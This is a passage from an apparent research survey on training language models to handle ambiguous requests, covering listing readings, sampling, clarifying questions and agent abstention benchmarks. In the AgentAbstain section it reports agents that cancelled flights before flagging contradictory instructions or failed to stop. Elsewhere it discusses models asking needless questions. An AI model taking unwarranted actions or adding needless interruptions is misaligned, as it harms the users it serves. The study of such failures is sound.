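The mix of training examples therefore matters a great deal. Only 30% of Ambrosia's training requests and 11% of Abg-CoQA's are ambiguous, so a model that could not tell ambiguous requests from clear ones would do best to give one answer every time. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the others three to one, which makes giving several answers the better default. Without this rebalancing, the model found every accepted answer for 9.2% of ambiguous Ambrosia requests, down from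 74.1%. They attribute the drop to the many easy, unambiguous examples dominating the learning signal, but the rewards alone would also push the model toward giving one answer.

*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes spurious answers even when a question is ambiguous. Its reward is based on F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example with three answers, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. If the model is sure of only one of the two accepted answers, giving that one alone earns an F1 of 2/3. Adding a guess raises this to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 1/2 if it is wrong, so adding the guess raises the expected F1 only if it is more than one third likely to be right.

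They also found that many questions that look unambiguous in a dataset are ambiguous. They had five models that search Wikipedia attempt 49,938 questions 16 times each, then had four other language models check the evidence. For 19% of the questions, they found well-supported answers that the dataset did not list. A precision reward would count those answers as mistakes and teach the model to leave out valid readings.

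### What training achieved

Saparina and Lapata trained two versions of Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, one on Abg-CoQA and one on Ambrosia. They tested the Ambrosia version on AmbiQT without further training. The main measure is full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous requests for which a model finds every accepted answer. The last column shows the percentage of a model's answers that were correct on Abg-CoQA questions with only one accepted answer.

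| Model | Full coverage, Abg-CoQA | Full coverage, Ambrosia | Full coverage, AmbiQT | Precision, clear Abg-CoQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 40.7 |

IntentRL beats supervised fine-tuning by 15 points on Ambrosia and by 40 on AmbiQT. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned what Ambrosia's databases and queries look like, which helped little on other data. IntentRL also hardly changed the model's scores on standard mathematics and knowledge tests.

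The comparison with larger models is less clear. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached only 16.0% full coverage on Ambrosia at its highest reasoning effort, but IntentRL was trained on Ambrosia and the prompted models were not. IntentRL led the 235B model by 56 points on Ambrosia but by only 11 on AmbiQT, which neither was trained on. The 235B model's answers to ambiguous AmbiQT requests were also more precise, at 63.2% against 58.2%. So much of IntentRL's lead on Ambrosia probably comes from learning what counts as a reading in that dataset. The 11-point lead on AmbiQT is still impressive for a model about one sixtieth the size.

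The weakest result is the 40.7% precision on clear Abg-CoQA questions. On average, about six in ten answers to a clear question were wrong or irrelevant, and training did not improve on the prompted model. Precision on clear Ambrosia requests was much higher, at 74.7%, perhaps because running a query is a more exact test than counting shared words.

Saparina and Lapata argue that answering extra readings is safer than silently committing to one that may be wrong. That is reasonable when a person will read the list and choose, but less convincing for an agent that has to act, or for someone who asked a clear question and has to sort through three answers.

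A later check can remove some spurious answers. The method in *What Is a Clarification?* has a model list possible answers and write a fully specified version of the question for each. The model then answers each new question several times, and the method keeps only the answers that the model reliably reproduces. This check raised precision in nearly all settings tested, usually with a small loss of recall. The check cannot catch a factual error that the model makes consistently.

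The reward depends only on the answers, so training doesn't directly require the readings to match them. In a human evaluation of 172 pairs, annotators judged that the reading fitted its answer about 90% of the time on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia. A version trained to list answers without readings had similar full coverage, 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia. The readings mainly help people understand the answers, which matters a lot when the answer is a database query.

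The film request shows that a list can contain the right answers without the right explanations. IntentRL gave five readings, four of which restated that the films should have a budget of 20 million. No explanation limited the budget to thrillers, but some of the SQL queries did, because they left out a pair of parentheses. The list therefore covered both meanings, but a user could not have learned this from the explanations. To prevent such repetition, the prompt that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use to propose readings instructs the model to merge those that the same answer would satisfy.

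### Comparisons with earlier methods

DisambigParse, the method in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), also lists readings, but in separate steps. A language model writes the readings it produces most readily, a second model trained for the purpose adds missing ones, and a third turns each reading into SQL. Training the system requires examples of correct readings as well as correct answers. On Ambrosia, it reached 30.5% full coverage, and 26.3% of its answers were correct, compared with 77.5% of IntentRL's.

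The two methods used different base models, but Saparina and Lapata also applied IntentRL to Llama 3.1 8B, which DisambigParse used to generate readings. That version reached 71.8%, so the base model explains little of the gap. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same model reached 64.9%, which suggests that most of the improvement over DisambigParse came from training one model to do the whole task, and a smaller part from reinforcement learning. On AmbiQT, DisambigParse found at least one accepted answer for 88.0% of requests, compared with 84.7% for IntentRL, but it found all accepted answers much less often.

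Saparina and Lapata also compare IntentRL with ACT, which trains a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's answers scored 83.0 for similarity in meaning to the accepted answers, against 75.1 for ACT's. This is weak evidence that listing readings works better than asking, because ACT used Zephyr 7B, a model from 2023, while IntentRL used a much newer one. A fair test would require training the same model with each method.

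A second experiment comes closer by using Qwen3 4B throughout. The model asked a clarifying question, a larger model supplied the replies that different users might give, and the first model answered each reply. Even with IntentRL's readings, the best version reached 55.3% full coverage on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% on Ambrosia, compared with 61.0% and 74.1% for listing the answers directly. However, the model had not been trained to ask questions, and some failures came from the simulated users. Giving the untrained model IntentRL's readings before it wrote its question raised full coverage on Abg-CoQA from 36.6% to 52.9%.

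### Whether repeated sampling reveals the missing readings

A much simpler approach would be to ask an ordinary model the same question many times. If the model assigns substantial probability to two readings, both should appear among its answers, and the listener could use their frequencies as weights in the averaging rule. Saparina and Lapata tested this in an appendix by giving the untrained Qwen3 4B the plain task, without mentioning ambiguity, and pooling its answers from five or ten independent attempts.

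On Abg-CoQA, full coverage was 10.6% with one attempt, 17.9% with five and 18.7% with ten. Asking the same model once for a list of plausible answers gave 35.8%. On Ambrosia, full coverage from sampling was 0% however many attempts the model had, and asking for a list gave only 2.3%. Because this small model did badly with both methods, the Ambrosia result is weak evidence about sampling. Abg-CoQA is better evidence, and the tiny gain from increasing the attempts from five to ten suggests that the model kept answering the same reading.

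Bad luck is unlikely to explain the missing reading, because a reading with a 30% chance of appearing in each attempt would be absent from all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If all the samples share one reading, averaging over them returns only that reading, and the model would then delete the logs without asking.

Saparina and Lapata conclude that ambiguity "is not inherently captured in the model's output distribution". Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because they used the sampling settings that Qwen's developers recommend. One of these settings keeps only the most likely next words, adding them until their combined probability reaches 80%. If the model gives 90% to a word that leads to one reading and 10% to a word that leads to another, it will never produce the second reading under this setting. The model may therefore still give some probability to the missing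 readings.

Larger models benefit more from being asked to list all plausible answers. *What Is a Clarification?* compares sampling a model 50 times with asking it once for such a list. It scores each model against the answers that model can give when someone spells out the reading. On 100 carefully checked factual questions, GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right set of answers 21% of the time with sampling and 35% with a single list. On Ambrosia, the figures were 7% and 11%.

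For two smaller models, sampling did better than listing on the factual questions, scoring 25% and 22% against 15% and 12%. Smaller models can give fewer of the answers, so the right set for them is more often a single answer, which sampling can find even if the model doesn't detect the ambiguity. Sampling can also find real alternatives when it draws on several models. Zhang and colleagues found them by pooling 80 attempts per question from five models.

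Even when the samples differ, the listener cannot tell why. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are X and half are Y. The question may be ambiguous, with both answers equally good, or it may have only one right answer that the model does not know. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, formalize this by splitting the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

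CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution of correct answers and p is the model's distribution. H(p\*) measures how varied the correct answers are, and KL(p\* ‖ p) measures how far p is from p\*. When p is split evenly between X and Y, KL is 0 bits if p\* is also split evenly, and 1 bit if only X is correct. The model's samples look the same in both cases, so no calculation based on p alone can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance.

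Tomov and colleagues then tested whether the spread of a model's answers could at least predict which questions it was more wrong about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on questions with a single answer, but only between 0.52 and 0.67 on two datasets of questions with several answers. They estimated the true distributions roughly, from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, but the drop is large and fits the earlier finding that ambiguity can lower a model's uncertainty estimates.

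Training can make a model's samples more varied. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to output random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. On distributions the models had not seen in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, although some became worse at arithmetic. A model's tendency to repeat one answer therefore seems to come at least partly from its usual training. With an ambiguous instruction, though, the model must work out how likely each reading is, instead of being given the distribution in the prompt.

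### Adding weights to the list

IntentRL supplies the readings and their answers, but not the probability that the speaker meant each reading, which marginalizing also requires. A listener that treated every reading as equally likely would often still choose well, since asking about the logs was the best choice over a wide range of probabilities.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to give a confidence for each answer on its list. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences, where the target is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a medical test that asked for three possible diagnoses, 77% of the listed diagnoses were correct. A model trained to give one answer and a confidence scored 65% over three separate attempts. The list also took less computation to produce. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43%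 of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

On the medical questions, the model's confidences were close to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of only 2 percentage points for the list as a whole. On trivia questions with key information removed, the gap was 44 points. The model's confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A listener that did this would leave no probability for readings it had not thought of.

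Other methods also produce weights. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) finds that models are better calibrated when they spread probability over several answers than when they state their confidence in a single answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get weights by prompting alone. After each turn of the conversation, their assistant refines the likely readings and drops the unlikely ones.

A model's confidence that an answer is correct can differ from the probability that the speaker meant it. Suppose 70 of 100 administrators who say "Remove the old logs" mean the test logs and 30 mean the access logs. If a dataset marks both readings as acceptable, the reward is highest when the model gives each a confidence of 1, even though one is more likely than the other. If the dataset instead records what each administrator meant, the best confidences are 0.7 and 0.3. Abg-CoQA, Ambrosia and AmbiQT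 record which answers are acceptable, so a model trained on them could learn which readings are possible but not how often speakers intend each one.

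## Training a model to ask before it acts

The speaker usually knows what they meant, so a listener that cannot tell could ask. Language models often guess instead, probably in part because of how developers train and test them.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that models guess what users mean because of preference training. The people who compare responses usually see only the next reply. A complete answer looks more helpful to them than a question, even if it assumes the wrong meaning, because they don't see the better answer that the question would have led to. The paper proposes judging each reply after one more exchange. If half the people who ask about "football" mean soccer and half mean the American game, a direct answer satisfies half of them, while a good question followed by two correct answers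 satisfies everyone. If they all meant the same game, the two replies would tie, and the direct answer would be preferred. Training three small models on these comparisons improved their F1 scores by 4–5% over training on ordinary comparisons. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish why commercial models guess.

Training data may also contain few examples where asking is right. Even some datasets built to study clarification consist mostly of clear questions. In PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, only 16% are ambiguous, so answering without asking is usually the right choice. In AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, the share is 79%. But adding examples may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 1,300 conversations chosen to demonstrate clarification, and it still asked no questions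 on PACIFIC.

The tests that developers report give them little reason to train models to ask questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 26 public coding benchmarks that six AI developers cited in model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, each task states the required behavior in advance, so a model gains little by asking. Some developers do train models to ask. Anthropic writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

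### Preferring a question to an answer

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces ACT, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses in which one asks a clarifying question and the other answers. In one example, a user wants a company's total liabilities, and the table gives $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The better response asks which year the user means, and the worse one is "$909". When the request is clear, the better response is the answer and the worse one is a needless question. The dataset supplies the better response, and a large language model writes the worse one.

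The model also learns from its own attempts. If it answers when it should have asked, or the reverse, its attempt replaces the worse response in the pair. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user replies to any question, and the conversation continues until the model answers. A good final answer makes the whole conversation the new better response, and a bad one makes it the new worse response. Each pair then goes into the loss that DPO minimizes:

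loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant that scales the difference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.

Trained on only 50 PACIFIC conversations, ACT scored 82.2 on choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for supervised fine-tuning. The score is macro F1, which gives the two choices equal weight even though most requests need an answer. With 250 conversations, the scores were closer, at 89.6 and 86.9. Simulating the rest of the conversation mainly improved the questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulation from the 50-conversation version, the choice score hardly changed, at 81.4, but the score for answers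 that followed a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

ACT learned much less about when to ask on Abg-CoQA. If 88% of the questions in a test are clear, a model that always answers makes the right choice 88% of the time and has a macro F1 of 46.8. Ordinary DPO with 250 conversations got exactly those two figures, so it had probably learned never to ask. ACT's macro F1 was only slightly better, at 53.3. ACT also needs labels showing which requests are ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues consider their trust in those labels the method's biggest limitation.

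### Putting a price on each question

The cost of a question depends on the person and the situation, so *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* puts prices in the assistant's prompt, α for each question and β for each word of the answer. The training reward is:

reward = accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the training conversations use an α of 0, 2 or 20.

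The assistant practices with a simulated user who knows the intended reading. A lucky guess can earn a high reward in a single conversation, so the method averages each strategy's reward over all the readings. If a guess scores 100 under one of two readings and 0 under the other, its average is 50. Ignoring the penalty for words, asking a question that always leads to the right answer scores higher whenever α is below 50. The method then trains the assistant on the best conversations that follow the strategy with the highest average reward.

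Asking a clarifying question also helps less if the model can't answer even after learning which reading the user meant. Before training, always asking raised accuracy on ambiguous PACIFIC questions from 52.3 to 62.7, so on average asking was worthwhile with a penalty of 2 per question but not with a penalty of 20. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose only 2 points, from 14.3 to 16.3, probably because the small model often didn't know the answer under either reading.

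Training made the assistant ask less often as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA, the share of conversations with a question fell from 55% when there was no penalty to 18% when α was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties in its prompt but no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, from 34% to 22%. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the trained assistant earned an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering.

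Its control over individual questions was weaker. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best strategy for a question, the assistant made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. Having to supply α is a bigger practical problem, because few people could say how many points of accuracy an interruption is worth. Inferring α from users' feedback is left to later work.

### Rewarding informative questions

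A question can come at the right moment and still be useless. Information gain measures how much the listener can expect a reply to reduce its doubt:

gain = H(goal) − Σ P(reply|question) × H(goal|question, reply)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The sum weights the uncertainty left after each possible reply by the probability of that reply.

Suppose someone says "Send Dana the budget" at a company with two Danas and two budgets, this year's and last year's. If the four readings are equally likely, the listener has 2 bits of doubt. Asking "This year's budget or last year's?" leaves two readings whatever the reply, which is 1 bit of doubt, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking "Shall I send it by email?" gets a "yes" under all four readings, so the listener still has 2 bits of doubt and the gain is 0. That "yes" is as uninformative as the instruction from the colleague who had never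 opened the folder.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this idea to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of an agent. Calculating the expected gain would require considering every possible goal and reply. They instead score the reply that actually comes back, using the true goal, which the simulation knows:

reward = log P(true goal|conversation, question, reply) − log P(true goal|conversation)

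In the budget example, a reply about the year raises the true goal's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, so the reward is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. After the email question the probability is still 1/4, so the reward is 0, the same as for not asking. In practice the goal is a written description, and the method averages over its tokens so that long descriptions do not count for more. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, since otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking any question.

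Deng and colleagues trained the questioner on simulated customer service for a shop, then paired it with five agents on shop tasks and on airline tasks, which it had not seen in training. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with the questioner asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model nearly five times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

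The gain is small partly because ambiguity caused few of the failures. One of the agents succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% with full instructions from the start. The questioner therefore gave this agent nearly all the improvement it would have gotten from full instructions. The airline test had only 50 tasks, though, so small differences may be chance. The reward also counts information that would not change what the agent does, a flaw it shares with REVOIR's uncertainty-reducing version.

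### Separating when to ask from how to ask

CIGAsk, the method that Li, Wu and Meng propose, gives a model separate rewards for the two skills, in addition to one for the accuracy of its final answer. To teach it how to ask, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns a reward based on the difference in log-probability. To teach it when to ask, the model gets a bonus or penalty that depends on the dataset's label:

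| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers the reward by 0.6 compared with asking, while a needless question lowers it by only 0.3. Suppose the model assigns probability a to a request being ambiguous. The average reward is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) for asking and −0.3a for answering, so this part of the reward favors asking whenever a is above 1/3, even if the request is probably clear.

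Li, Wu and Meng trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without each reward and tested them on PACIFIC:

| Rewards added to answer accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | F1 after asking | F1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Information reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| Timing bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 70.0 | 74.4 |
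| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The timing bonus has a much larger effect than the information reward on how often the model asks, and the information reward improves the answers that follow. In one example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

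Because most requests are clear, a model that asks questions on 26% of them can ask more needless questions than useful ones. Out of 1,000 requests with PACIFIC's 16% share of ambiguous ones, it would ask about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones. When Li, Wu and Meng applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, it asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would be about 130 useful questions and 26 needless ones. They trained each version only once, so it is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the base model and how much from chance.

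CIGAsk had a higher F1 than ACT (70.9 against 68.1) and the steerable assistant (77.4 against 72.6) when the base models matched, but the tests differed, so this is only weak evidence that CIGAsk is better.

Freezing the copy of the model that scores the questions also helped. When the model scored its own questions as it trained, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, and its overall F1 fell to 60.7. Li, Wu and Meng attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changes. However, Deng and colleagues let their model score itself and its reward rose steadily, so the problem may depend on the task or the details of training.

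The simulated user also affects what the model learns. When trained with a weak simulator, which replied correctly in one of the eight cases the researchers checked, the model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. Asking less often makes sense when a user gives bad answers, but the model could also ask less often with people who would have answered well.

### Whether agents stop in time

These methods train small models, mostly to answer questions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 larger models as agents that use tools for tasks such as booking travel or managing files. The AgentAbstain benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that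 always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability p would pass p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted but only 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped. Only Opus 4.7 was more reliable at stopping than at acting. The agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to report information.

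Some agents noticed the problem too late, including seven models that canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output. In another 17.8% of all runs where stopping was right, the agent took no harmful action but also didn't clearly refuse or ask, which leaves the user unsure what happened.

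AgentAbstain gives the same credit for refusing as for asking, so it is a weak measure of whether agents ask good questions. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better.

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 sessions of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). An earlier question might have prevented some of those interruptions, but Anthropic cautions that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary.

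### The case against asking

A question interrupts someone, and the answer may come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing by giving agents a missing piece of information at fixed points during a task. In one set of tasks where the instruction left the goal unclear, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 0.78 when the information arrived 10% of the way through. It fell to 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%, compared with 0.40 for agents that never received it. Other information stayed useful for longer. On coding tasks with a missing rule, the chance was still 0.68 when agents learned the rule 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when they never learned it.

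Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, which is far too late if the goal is unclear.

Asking about everything would be a burden too. The real coding tasks in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) leave an average of 4.53 important requirements unstated, so an agent that asked about each would need four or five answers before it started.

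The training methods account only crudely for these downsides of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method uses the burden of asking only to break ties, so even a tiny improvement justifies a question. ACT discourages questions only when the dataset labels a request as clear. Deng and colleagues' reward penalizes a useless question only if the exchange makes the true goal seem less likely. CIGAsk applies a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear request but none for the time that a justified question takes. With the steerable assistant, a user who is going to bed could raise α to discourage questions, although the assistant still asked in 18% of conversations at the highest penalty used in training. All five methods use simulated users who reply to good questions, so none of them teaches a model what to do when no reply comes.

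Sometimes the user is available but doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to make it retry failed payments. The shop's records show that many of these payments actually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to find it in the records.

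They built 64 tasks of this kind and found that eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than they did with complete instructions. The models could question a simulated user and submit their work up to four times, learning what had gone wrong, but this did not close the gap. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of as a complete list of requirements, raised its score by 16 to 34 points. Most of the remaining failures came from poor use of the available evidence. Some agents never opened the record they needed, and others fixed the one case the user had reported without finding the rule behind it.

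## When stronger listeners recover from poor instructions

A listener often has to act on a poor instruction that it can't ask about, and a more capable listener should cope better. It can skip over padding or work out which of two meanings the speaker had in mind. But it may not be able to recover from an instruction that is wrong. VanderHoeven and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and tested it with teams of language models that build block structures together. The theorem has serious problems, and the experiments support only part of the idea.

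### Three Directors and a Builder

The task comes from a puzzle for four people. Three Directors each see one side of a target structure made of large Lego blocks, so none of them can work out the whole structure alone. A Builder, who cannot see the target, places the blocks. The structure has three layers on a three-by-three grid. Blocks come in five colors and two sizes, and the larger size covers two neighboring positions.

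In a recording of people doing the puzzle, one Director describes a block only as "The long." The Builder moves a block only after asking which one is that color, suggesting green, and hearing from another Director that the bottom one is green. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) count 23 remarks in about 30 seconds before that move. They built a text-only simulator in which language models play all four roles, and VanderHoeven and colleagues use it for their experiments.

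Each game lasts 20 turns. On every turn the Builder receives three instructions and follows one of them by placing or removing a single block. The move fails if it is physically impossible, such as placing a block where nothing would support it. The Builder may also ask for clarification, but models seldom do. In Nath and colleagues' own tests, the Builder asked at most once in roughly 400 turns with each of 15 Director models.

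The Builder's standard prompt tells it to work out a block's layer by counting the blocks on the board and to "never trust director-specified layers". The Builder can also have a move exploration tool, which simulates a move and reports how much closer it would bring the board to the target. Under the tool's instructions, the Builder should try each Director's instruction once and submit exactly the move that makes the most progress. The tool helps the Builder a lot because it measures progress toward a structure that the Builder is not supposed to see.

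VanderHoeven and colleagues score each turn from 0 to 6. A failed move gets 0, a request for clarification gets 1 and a legal move gets at least 2. A legal move earns another point for each of four conditions: the move is right for the target structure, it is right for the Director's own view, everything on the board is now correct, and a language model judges that the Directors agreed on the move. The point for a correct board is worth 0 when the board has been wrong for one turn, 0.5 after two and 0.75 after three, so that the Builder is not punished repeatedly for an old mistake.

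A high score therefore doesn't always mean a good move. If the Directors agree on a wrong block and the board has been wrong for three turns, placing that block earns 2 + 1 + 0.75 = 3.75. If the Directors disagree and the last mistake is recent, placing exactly the right block earns 2 + 2 = 4. A simpler measure is completion, the percentage of the target correctly in place. Some games start with part of the structure already built, so the results give the change in completion since the start.

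The task is easy for a model that has all the information. A single Builder that saw all three sides and chose from three suitable moves at each step raised completion from about 30% to 92% with GPT-4.1-mini and to 93% with GPT-5.4-mini. When every agent saw all three sides but the Builder had to work from the Directors' instructions, the gains were only 10.1 and 16.1 percentage points. VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to noisy communication. But the Builder also lost its list of suitable moves, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from communication.

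With private views, teams using only one of these models gained about 6 points, even with the exploration tool. A structure fills 21 to 25 positions, so they added one or two correct positions in 20 turns. In 200 games that GPT-4.1-mini agents played to generate training data, completion rose by 28.0 points on average when the board started empty but fell by 4.9 points when the first two layers were already correct.

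### What the theorem claims

The theorem sets out when an instruction is "fully actionable". Let U be the set of facts the instruction conveys, including those from every reading it could bear. Let D be the facts in the Director's private view, and W the facts already true of the board. The instruction has to meet two conditions:

Admissible: every fact in U is in D, and at least one fact in U is not in W

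Recoverable: |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)| = 1

The numerator is the number of facts in the instruction that match the Director's view. The denominator counts everything the instruction conveys plus everything the Director could still usefully say (D \ W, the facts in the private view that are not yet true of the board).

Each of Grice's maxims corresponds to part of this framework. A false instruction breaks the first half of admissibility, and an irrelevant one breaks the second half because it adds nothing new. Padding, omission and ambiguity make the fraction smaller than 1. VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that admissibility doesn't depend on the listener, because if an instruction never pointed to a right action, even a better listener could find one only by luck. But recoverability comes in degrees, and they argue that a more capable listener can pick out the accurate part of a padded or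 unclear instruction.

They therefore predict that false and irrelevant instructions will lead to failed moves, while padded and unclear ones will lead to legal moves that are often wrong. They also predict that a stronger listener will help only with the padded and unclear ones.

### Problems with the definitions

Applied strictly, the definitions do not distinguish padded instructions from false ones. The proof defines padding as conveying a fact that is not in D, which is also how the theorem defines a false instruction. The first condition therefore rules out padded instructions too, and by the theorem's reasoning no listener could recover from them.

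Ambiguity has the same problem. U includes the facts from every reading, so an unintended reading that doesn't match the Director's view adds a false fact to U and makes the instruction inadmissible. Omission is the only fault left of those that were supposed to be recoverable, which is awkward because no listener can recover a missing detail from the words.

The fraction also gives strange scores to good instructions. Suppose the board is empty and a Director sees nine small blocks. "Put a small blue block at the left of the bottom layer" is true, relevant and clear, and the Builder can carry it out immediately. But it scores 1/9 because it conveys only one of nine missing facts. The full proof removes facts that the Director has already mentioned, so if the Director describes one block per turn, the score rises to 1/8 on the second turn and eventually to 1 for the last block. To score 1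 on the first turn, the Director would have to describe all nine blocks, even though the Builder can move only one.

The Director could even raise the score by listing what everyone can already see, which most people would call padding. If four of the nine blocks are in place, an instruction about one of the other five scores 1/5. If the Director first lists the four blocks on the board, U contains five true facts and the score becomes 5/9.

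The claim about stronger listeners doesn't follow from the definitions either. By the theorem's corollary, a sufficiently capable listener recovers everything in U. But U includes the padding and the unintended readings, so a listener could recover all of it without picking out the accurate part. It is reasonable to assume that a capable listener can pick it out, but the experiments need to test that assumption.

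A speaker's intention can also be obvious even when the instruction is false. In one game from Nath and colleagues, a Director asked the Builder to remove a large orange block from the "bottom layer", but the orange block was on the middle layer, on top of a blue one. Anyone looking at the board could have guessed which block the Director meant, and the Builder had been prompted to ignore stated layers. The Builder still tried on three turns to take a block from the bottom layer, which was impossible.

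Noise around a correct instruction still seems easier to deal with than an instruction with nothing correct in it. But the theorem doesn't establish this, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### False and irrelevant instructions

For the results on each maxim, VanderHoeven and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the weaker Builder and GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger one. Both had the exploration tool and a prompt that encouraged them to think about what the Directors meant. The five kinds of Director were GPT-5.4-mini, the open model Qwen3.5 9B, and three versions of Qwen3.5 9B with further training.

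Quality was tested by having GPT-4.1-mini check whether each instruction gave the color, size and layer that the Director could see. Moves succeeded more often when more of these details were right, but a move counted as successful if it was merely legal. Naming the wrong color doesn't make a block impossible to place, so it is unclear why false instructions should lead to illegal moves rather than legal but wrong ones.

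Across all the experiments, the stronger Builder made many more legal moves but hardly any more that were fully correct:

| Score for the turn | GPT-4.1-mini Builder | GPT-5.4-mini Builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (failed, or asked for clarification) | 23.0% | 9.0% |
| 2–5 (legal, with some points missing) | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| 5–6 (correct or nearly so) | 24.7% | 25.8% |

VanderHoeven and colleagues read this as support for the theorem, since a stronger listener can find a legal move in a false instruction but not the right one. But the table covers every kind of instruction, so if the stronger Builder were also recovering the right action from padded and unclear instructions, the share of top scores should have risen noticeably. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.4-mini is better at following the rules for stacking blocks.

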